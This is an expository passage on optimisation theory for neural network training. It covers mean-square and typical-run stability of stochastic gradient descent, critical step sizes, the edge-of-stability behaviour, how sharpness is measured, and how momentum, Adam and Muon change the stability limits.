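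Random steps can even make typical runs converge to a maximum. Let the two losses be −x² and ½x², whose average, −¼x², has its maximum at 0. With η = 0.8, a step multiplies x by 2.6 or 0.2, and in a typical run |x| shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step. Saddle avoidance for a fixed map therefore does not extend to every random map. This does not happen when steps are small enough, because the Lyapunov exponent is then about −η times the average curvature, which makes it positive at a maximum, where the curvature is negative.

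### A spectral radius for the mean square

The mean-square test is again a spectral-radius test because second moments evolve linearly. Let Σ be the average of eeᵀ, the matrix whose entries are the average products of two components of the error. Each batch is independent of the current error, so

Σ(t+1) = average of MΣ(t)Mᵀ.

If we write the n² entries of Σ as one vector, this rule multiplies that vector by the average of M ⊗ M, the n² × n² matrix of all products of two entries of M. The mean-square error tends to zero from every starting point if the spectral radius of this average is below 1.

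Consider two parameters, x and y, and the losses ½x² and ½(x + y)², with one loss chosen at random with equal probability at each step. With η = 1, a step on the first loss moves (x, y) to (0, y), and a step on the second moves it to (−y, −x). If A, B and C are the averages of x², xy and y² before a step, their averages afterwards are ½C, ½B and ½(A + C). This linear map has eigenvalues 0.81, 0.5 and −0.31, so the mean-square error eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step. The same calculation for general η shows that the mean-square error converges to zero for step sizes below about 1.13, whereas gradient descent on the average loss converges for step sizes below about 1.53.

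Wu, Ma and E (2018) used mean-square stability to study which minima stochastic gradient descent selects. In one variable, if the batch curvature has average a and variance σ², the condition is (1 − ηa)² + η²σ² < 1, or

η < 2a/(a² + σ²).

A minimum must therefore be flat enough, and its curvature must not vary too much between batches. For problems with several parameters, they gave only an implicit sufficient condition. Ma and Ying (2021) found a necessary and sufficient condition, but checking it requires maximising over all possible second-moment matrices.

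Mulayoff and Michaeli, in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, removed the maximisation. A second-moment matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalue of the n² × n² matrix might have belonged to a pattern of errors that cannot occur. They prove that it always belongs to a possible one. The critical step size, the largest that is stable in the mean square, is then

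η* = 2/λmax(C⁺D),

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, an inverse that ignores the directions C sends to zero, and

C = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H), D = (1 − p)H ⊗ H + p × (average of Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ).

Here Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i, and p = (N − b)/(b(N − 1)) for batches of b examples out of N. With full batches p is zero, and the formula reduces to 2/λmax. For large N, p is about 1/b. The limit is the same as for a method that takes a full-batch step with probability 1 − p and a single-example step with probability p. Moderate batches therefore behave much like gradient descent unless the examples' Hessians differ greatly.

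The critical step size never falls as the batch grows, but the step-size limit for typical runs can. Suppose half the examples in a large training set have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3. At η = 1.25, typical runs converge with single examples but diverge with batches of two, because the average curvature of a pair is often 2, which multiplies x by −1.5.

### The exact limit for a linear neuron

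The n² × n² matrix is far too large to compute for a real network, but for a single linear neuron the problem shrinks to n numbers. Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, studies a neuron whose output is a weighted sum of n independent Gaussian inputs with variances λ₁, …, λₙ. With the loss ½(error)², these variances are also the curvatures of the average loss. Each step uses one new example, and a teacher neuron of the same form supplies the targets. If uᵢ is the mean squared error of the i-th weight, one step gives

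uᵢ ← (1 − 2ηλᵢ + 2η²λᵢ²)uᵢ + η²λᵢS, where S = Σλⱼuⱼ.

S is the mean squared prediction error, and it couples the weights, because an error in any weight makes the updates to all the others noisier. At the critical step size there is a set of uᵢ that stays constant, so uᵢ = ηS/(2(1 − ηλᵢ)). Multiplying by λᵢ and summing gives

Σ ηλᵢ/(2(1 − ηλᵢ)) = 1,

whose only solution below 1/λmax is the critical step size. Signal-processing researchers derived this condition in the 1980s for an adaptive filter that uses the same update.

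The solution lies between 2/(tr H + 2λmax) and 2/tr H, where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. Many moderate curvatures together can therefore force a tiny step, whereas the limit for gradient descent depends only on the largest curvature. The table gives the limits for 1,000 weights and a largest curvature of 1, for which gradient descent allows any step below 2.

| Curvatures | Critical step size |
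|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 0.002 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 0.25 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 0.61 |

For the last row, adding more weights barely changes the limit, because their curvatures add so little to the sum.

With batches of b examples, the critical step size is at least 2b/(tr H + (b + 1)λmax), with equality when all curvatures are equal. This bound grows in proportion to b until b is comparable to tr H/λmax, the effective rank of the inputs, and then levels off at 2/λmax. With n = 1,000 curvatures all equal to 1, it is 0.02 for b = 10, 1.0 for b = 1,000 and 1.8 for b = 10,000. Larger batches do not save data here. At the best step size, which is half the critical one, each step removes a fraction b/(n + b + 1) of the squared error. That is 1/(n + b + 1) per example, which falls as b grows.

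The same equation holds for a method that has no batches. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses optimisers that never compute a gradient and instead estimate the slope along one random direction u from two values of the loss. On a quadratic loss, a step changes the error e by −η(uᵀHe)u. The vector H^½e evolves exactly like the weight errors of a linear neuron with inputs H^½u, so the critical step size is the same.

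### Momentum at small and large batches

For gradient descent, momentum raises the stability limit from 2/λmax to 2(1 + β)/λmax. With random batches it can lower it instead. In one variable, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find that the critical step size of the heavy-ball method satisfies

1/η* = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β)),

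with a and σ² as before. Momentum shrinks the first term, which comes from the average curvature, and enlarges the second, which comes from its variation. When the noise dominates, the limit is that of plain stochastic gradient descent with the longer step η/(1 − β). Andreyev and colleagues prove that this also holds to leading order for several parameters, if η is small.

For the training set with equal numbers of curvatures 1 and 3, the variance is σ² = 1/b, and the limits are:

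| Batch size | No momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| all examples | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Momentum raises the limit when σ²/a² is below (1 − β)/(1 + β), which here requires a batch size of at least five. In small image networks, Andreyev and colleagues found that a measure of batch curvature settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. Their theory supports the small-batch level only indirectly, through the reduction to plain stochastic gradient descent.

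### Minima that do not fit every example

If some batch gradients are not zero at the minimum, each step also adds a random push. Let the two losses be ½(x − 3)² and (3/2)(x + 1)². The curvatures are again 1 and 3 and the average loss has its minimum at 0, but the gradients there are −3 and 3. The average of x still tends to zero for η < 1, while the average of x² tends to

9η/(4 − 5η)

for η < 0.8. The iterates therefore fluctuate around the minimum and never settle. Their root-mean-square distance from it is 0.15 for η = 0.01, 0.51 for η = 0.1 and 3.5 for η = 0.7, and it grows without limit as η approaches 0.8. The critical step size is the same as before, but below it the mean square now stays bounded instead of tending to zero.

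Mulayoff and Michaeli prove the general version for minima where every example's Hessian is positive semidefinite. For small η, the mean squared distance from the minimum is proportional to η, so reducing η lowers the loss. This is one explanation for the drop in loss that engineers see when they reduce the learning rate. In flat directions nothing pulls the iterate back, so if the example gradients have components there, the linearised iterate performs a random walk and its mean squared distance from the start grows without limit.

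For η between 0.8 and 4/3, typical runs of the example still settle into steady fluctuations, but with infinite variance. The probability that |x| exceeds a large value z falls like z^(−α), where α is the exponent for which the average of |1 − ηh|^α equals 1. For η = 0.9, α is the 1.25 found above. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, point out that random batch Hessians generically produce such power-law tails. They predict the mean and covariance of the parameters over many runs. In a small network that distinguishes two handwritten digits, their covariance prediction became worse as the tail of the losses across runs became heavier.

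### Which criterion describes training?

Mulayoff and Michaeli argue for the mean-square criterion because the typical-run criterion predicts that stochastic gradient descent can converge far beyond the limit of gradient descent, as it does between 1 and 4/3 in the scalar example. Cohen and colleagues (2021) and Gilmer and colleagues (2022) did not observe this in extensive experiments. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, also define their limit by the mean square.

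Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, report evidence for the typical-run criterion from a language model with 150 million parameters. At saved checkpoints they replaced the loss with a convex quadratic approximation, froze Adam's preconditioner, and continued training with different step sizes η and batch sizes b, using ten random seeds for each pair. If a pair (η, b) is stable in the mean square, so is every pair whose η and η/b are no larger. Halving both η and b leaves η/b unchanged, so it should never cause divergence. In some of their runs it did, which suggests that training at the original pair was stable for typical runs but not in the mean square.

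The evidence is incomplete because it excludes the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Without this filter, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike. The filter changes the comparison between the criteria because the mean square is most sensitive to rare extremes.

The two criteria often nearly agree when there are many parameters. For a linear neuron with n equal curvatures of 1, a step on an input vector z shortens the error exactly when η‖z‖² < 2. If n is large, ‖z‖² is close to n for almost every input, so both limits on η are close to 2/n. They differ most when a few directions or a few examples dominate, as in the scalar example.

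Finite experiments also tend to measure typical behaviour, whatever the definition. Cai and colleagues simulate a local quadratic model for a fixed number of steps and look for the smallest step size at which the parameters move past a cutoff. In the scalar example with η = 0.9, the chance that the error ever grows a hundredfold is at most 0.3%, so such a simulation would almost always miss the mean-square instability. In Cai and colleagues' language-model runs, the simulations stayed bounded at every tested step size when the batch was small enough. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to the simulations running for at most 50 steps, which process very little text at small batch sizes. When they instead ran each test long enough to process a tenth of the training data, the model was within a factor of two of the stability limit at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024.

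## How well does the linear test describe neural network training?

Applying the test to a network requires the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, called the sharpness. The language model that Meterez and colleagues trained has 168 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries. That is far too many to store, so researchers measure sharpness without forming the full matrix.

### Measuring sharpness

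The product Hv of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as x moves along v. For small h, (∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x))/h approximates Hv and requires two gradient evaluations. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients, gives the exact product with a similar amount of computation.

Power iteration starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by H, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its curvature, so the component along the direction of largest curvature comes to dominate, and vᵀHv then estimates that curvature. Convergence is slow when the two largest curvatures are close. If they differ by 1%, it takes about 690 multiplications to shrink the second component a thousandfold relative to the first.

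The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps all the vectors. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, then computes the eigenvalues of the small matrix that represents H restricted to the space they span. The estimates of the largest and smallest eigenvalues converge first. In the 1% example about 40 products are enough, which take about as much compute as 80 steps of gradient descent. The method needs so few because it in effect finds the best polynomial in H, and Young's step sizes beat a constant step for the same reason.

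Power iteration can also be misleading, because it finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative. When Meterez and colleagues rescaled the Hessian by Adam's preconditioner, the negative eigenvalues for their large-batch model were much larger in magnitude than the positive ones.

Smaller eigenvalues take far more computation and memory to resolve. Meterez and colleagues ran Lanczos for 1,200 matrix-vector products, each computed on 10 million tokens (word pieces), which resolved eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. One run processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the model trained on, and its stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes.

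Using the Hessian of a single batch takes less computation, but it biases the sharpness upwards. If two batches have Hessians diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 3), each has sharpness 3, while their average has sharpness 1.5. The smallest eigenvalue is biased downwards in the same way. Cai and colleagues therefore use a stochastic form of power iteration that estimates the smallest eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian.

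### The current point is not a fixed point

The results proved so far about multipliers apply at a fixed point, but during training the gradient is not zero and the point x moves at every step. The matrix I − ηH(x) still describes how the gap between two nearby orbits changes in one step, but the matrix is different at the next step, and a product of matrices can behave quite differently from its factors.

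In practice, researchers replace the loss with its quadratic approximation at the current point and ask whether gradient descent would diverge on it. Networks in training usually have some negative curvature, which makes gradient descent on the quadratic diverge at every step size, so most studies use a heuristic and check only whether λmax exceeds 2/η.

Part of the linear test holds even far from a minimum. Litman's formula for the change in loss implies that a step lowers the loss if the curvature along the step stays below 2/η.

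### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with exact gradients and measured the sharpness during training. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained to classify 5,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below its limit of 600. With η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200 partway through. The iterates then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, moving further at each step, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss spike.

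The loss then resumed its fall, with many brief rises, whereas a quadratic loss would have kept growing. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and the rise in sharpness that leads to it progressive sharpening. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit, so the step size had evidently been limiting it.

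Saddle avoidance and its extension to sharp minima imply only that a run that converges will end with sharpness at most 2/η. The new finding was that the sharpness of networks rises to this bound during training and stays near it. This held for eleven architectures on the CIFAR-10 subset with two loss functions each, for a small transformer on text, and for deep linear networks.

Staying below the limit can take many more iterations. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image network, along the gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. Gradient descent with a step small enough for that peak would need at least 16,622 iterations, whereas training with η = 0.16 took 329. They also tried resetting the step to 1/λmax throughout training, as textbooks advise. This lowered the loss at every step but performed clearly worse than a fixed step of 1/λmax measured at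 the start.

Sharpness rises less than usual in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, it usually drops late in training, because the loss's second derivative shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. With random batches, sharpness does not always settle, and when it does, no simple formula in η gives the level it settles at.

### Why the iterates do not diverge

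Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the second half of this behaviour with the third-order term of the loss. The push of −½ηp²∇λmax that a swing of size p along the steepest direction causes near a surface of minima also acts at any other point. Let y be the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. To leading order,

p ← −(1 + ηy)p, y ← y + η(a − ½bp²),

where a = −∇f · ∇λmax measures how fast following the gradient raises the sharpness, and b = ‖∇λmax‖².

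While p is small, the sharpness rises by ηa per step. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the swing grows. When p² exceeds 2a/b, the sharpness starts to fall. It drops below 2/η, the swing shrinks, and the cycle starts again. Suppose η = 0.01, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step while p is small, and the swing is 1% of √(2a/b) when the sharpness reaches 2/η = 200. If the equations are treated as continuous in time, the sharpness cycles between about 191 and 209, and the swing peaks at 3.4 times √(2a/b).

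In terms of |p| instead of p, this small system has a fixed point at |p| = √(2a/b), y = 0. Its multipliers, 1 ± iη√(2a), lie just outside the unit circle, so in discrete time the cycles slowly widen. In a network, a and b also change during training.

Over a full cycle the sharpness returns to its starting value, so p² averages 2a/b. The average step is then −η(∇f + (a/b)∇λmax), which is the gradient step with its component along ∇λmax removed. Gradient descent at the edge therefore behaves as if it were minimising f subject to λmax ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove that the iterates stay close to such a constrained path, assuming that a is positive and that only one curvature is near the limit. Cohen and colleagues saw the next few curvatures also level off near 2/η, so the second assumption eventually fails in their networks.

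Later work turns the averaging into differential equations. Jeremy Cohen and others (2025) derived central flows, smooth paths that model the time-averaged iterates of gradient descent and RMSProp. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, follow the midpoint of two consecutive iterates and the gap between them. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two iterates, and this equation is exact before they pass to continuous time. Their models of momentum, Adam and six other methods tracked the real iterates much better than equations that ignore the oscillations.

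None of this explains why the sharpness rises. Damian and colleagues assume the rise, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know its cause. Litman objects that such accounts are local, because they explain how the sharpness regulates itself near 2/η but not what drives it there from an arbitrary start.

### Limits for other optimisers

In Cohen and colleagues' runs with momentum, the sharpness rose to each method's limit and levelled off. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, that limit is 380 for heavy-ball and 136 for Nesterov's method, compared with 200 for gradient descent.

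With small batches, momentum instead lowers the level at which the curvature plateaus. Andreyev and colleagues checked that this plateau marks a real limit by restarting runs from saved checkpoints with changed settings. A slightly larger step, a smaller batch or more momentum made the loss spike, after which the curvature settled at a new plateau. A smaller step, a larger batch or less momentum let the curvature start rising again.

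For Adam the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H, where D is the diagonal matrix of √s + ε. Jeremy Cohen and others (2022) found that training with exact gradients keeps it near the limit given earlier for fixed s, 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)). Fong and Yang find that this is only part of the picture. In a ResNet, an image network, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above the limit, especially with β₁ = 0. What stayed near the limit was the curvature along the preconditioned gradient,

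η(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) × gᵀD⁻¹HD⁻¹g / gᵀD⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient. They call it the active curvature, and in these units the limit is 2.

Preconditioned curvature and active curvature can differ because s shrinks at a coordinate with no gradient. The preconditioned curvature there climbs towards λ/ε, but the optimiser takes no step along that coordinate, so no instability results. Measuring the active curvature takes a single Hessian-vector product.

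If the multiplier along the gradient is near −1, successive gradients should also point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed such reversals in image networks, recurrent networks and the language model GPT-2 medium. Averaging the iterates cancelled much of the oscillation and often gave a lower loss.

A general formula covers any method whose step is a fixed weighted sum of past gradients. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, collect the weights q₀, q₁, q₂, … into Q(z) = q₀ + q₁/z + q₂/z² + …. On a quadratic, the multipliers for curvature λ solve

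z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0.

For heavy-ball, Q(z) = z/(z − β), and clearing the fraction gives the usual characteristic polynomial. If a multiplier first leaves the unit circle at −1, the stability limit is λ = 2/(ηQ(−1)). For some filters it leaves at another point on the circle, which then determines the limit.

The formula for the sharpness limit is exact on a fixed quadratic but was much less accurate in training. Lee and Lee trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisers and divided the measured sharpness by the predicted limit. The ratios ranged from 0.79 to 21, with the highest for AdaGrad. Heavy-ball, Adam and AdamW had medians between 0.95 and 0.97, but the ratio for plain gradient descent was 0.90 at the smallest step size and 1.62 at the largest.

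A proposed replacement uses the step the optimiser actually takes. If the update is −ηu, the loss changes by −ηA + ηB, where A = g · u and B is η/2 times uᵀH̄u, with H̄ a weighted average of the Hessian along the step. The ratio B/A has medians near or below 1 for every optimiser. This is unsurprising, because whenever A is positive, B/A < 1 means exactly that the loss fell on that step, so any successful run should mostly satisfy it. The ratio is a useful diagnostic, but it does not predict where the sharpness will settle.

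In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied training before the edge of stability for ten optimisers, using batches of 4,096 and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They plot results against the effective step ηQ(1), which for heavy-ball is η/(1 − β). At small effective steps, the sharpness and loss curves of all ten optimisers almost coincide. As the step grows, the final sharpness first falls and then rises, again almost independently of the optimiser. The curves separate only at the edge, where the sharpness is inversely proportional to the step, with a different constant for each filter. This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network and the data, while the optimiser determines where it stops.

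Muon doesn't fit the pattern. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small tanh network on a subset of CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9 and two step sizes. In both runs the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the expected limit of 3.8/η, but the loss did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's steps align poorly with the steep directions, but they did not test this.

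The limit is also doubtful here because it treats the preconditioner as fixed. Adam's preconditioner changes slowly, but Muon recomputes its own from the current momentum at every step. For a single weight, an idealised Muon step is the sign of the momentum m. A small change in a nonzero m does not change this step, whereas treating the preconditioner 1/|m| as fixed implies that the step changes in proportion to m. Čović and colleagues do not determine the true boundary.

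### Non-symmetric Jacobians in training

Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, argues that the spectral radius can miss instabilities because the Jacobians of momentum and Adam are not symmetric, which can allow the transient growth described earlier. Ghosh's example is heavy-ball on a quadratic with λ = 5, η = 0.18 and β = 0.9, where ρ(J) is 0.949 but one step can stretch an error by a factor of 5.1.

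Much of that factor comes from the choice of units. Ghosh's velocity is a running sum of gradients, so an error of 1 in x adds 5 to the velocity. When the velocity is measured in the same units as x, no error grows by more than 43%, and after step 8 every error is smaller than at the start. For Adam without momentum and with a frozen preconditioner, rescaling each parameter by the square root of its preconditioner entry makes the Jacobian symmetric, which removes the growth entirely.

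Ghosh also trained a network with 241 parameters using momentum. The loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95 and then settled. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout and did not distinguish the two phases. The eigenvector condition number, ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖ for a matrix V of eigenvectors, was mostly between 50 and 500 during the spikes and between 10 and 30 afterwards.

This shows that ρ(J) is a poor warning sign in training, though non-symmetry may not be the reason. Flat directions give a multiplier of 1 and negative curvature gives one above 1, whether or not the loss is spiking. Sharpness did give a warning, passing Ghosh's threshold of 11.1 at about step 10, while the condition number gave none before the first two spikes. But 11.1 is 2/η, the limit for plain gradient descent. The limit for heavy-ball is 21.1, so passing 11.1 does not by itself push a multiplier out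 of the unit circle. The link between linear growth and loss spikes is a conjecture, as Ghosh says.

### Is a quadratic model good enough?

The evidence against the linear test comes from training at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues call this regime "inherently non-quadratic" because gradient descent on the quadratic approximation quickly diverges, while real training makes progress. Damian and colleagues attribute the difference to the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which brings the sharpness back down.

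Cai and colleagues also found that negative curvature makes the quadratic model diverge at any step size, even while the real run stays stable. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, and the smallest eigenvalue was negative throughout. After the warm-up phase, its magnitude was at most about a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, but that was enough to cause the divergence. When they added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part, a typical quadratic stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the step size used in training and diverged at 1.2 times.

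This second failure goes away when the step size drops far enough, but it can return if the sharpness then rises enough. Very large steps produced the opposite problem. At the most extreme setting, the quadratic model was stable only up to about a tenth of the step size in use, but the real run still trained, to a worse loss.

Meterez and colleagues argue that the linear test describes training well. They saved their model after every tenth of training and continued from each checkpoint for another tenth on a simplified loss, keeping Adam and its step-size schedule. One version of the loss keeps the cross-entropy but replaces the network's outputs with their linear approximation, and the other replaces the whole loss with a convex quadratic. The table shows the percentage of the run for which each version predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth. The maximum is 10, because each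 continuation lasts a tenth of the run.

| Batch size | Simplified loss | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linearised network | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | quadratic | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | linearised network | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | quadratic | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | linearised network | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

The quadratic approximation describes late training remarkably well but is nearly useless before the halfway point. Even its late success depends on conditions. The approximation leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative, so the failure that Cai and colleagues found cannot occur in it. The comparison uses a running average of the parameters, which smooths out the swings that third-order terms act on. The step size also fell along a cosine curve, which takes training away from the edge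 of stability. With a constant step size, the simplified models tracked the real run very poorly.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Alex Damian is an author of both the self-stabilisation paper and the defence of quadratics. A quadratic has fixed curvature, so it cannot show sharpness rising to 2/η or being pushed back down, but it can predict the loss over a stretch of training in which the curvature barely changes. Adam, however, stays near the stability limit even on a fixed quadratic, because of feedback from its average of squared gradients. Both groups freeze that average when they test stability, which removes the feedback.

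They also disagree about the size of the negative curvature. Cai and colleagues find that it is small compared with the positive curvature. Meterez and colleagues, who use the Hessian rescaled by Adam, find that it is as large as the positive curvature at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. The largest of these negative eigenvalues belong to a single type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, because their s decays towards zero and inflates any curvature there. If they are right, the extreme values reflect the frozen preconditioner more than the loss.
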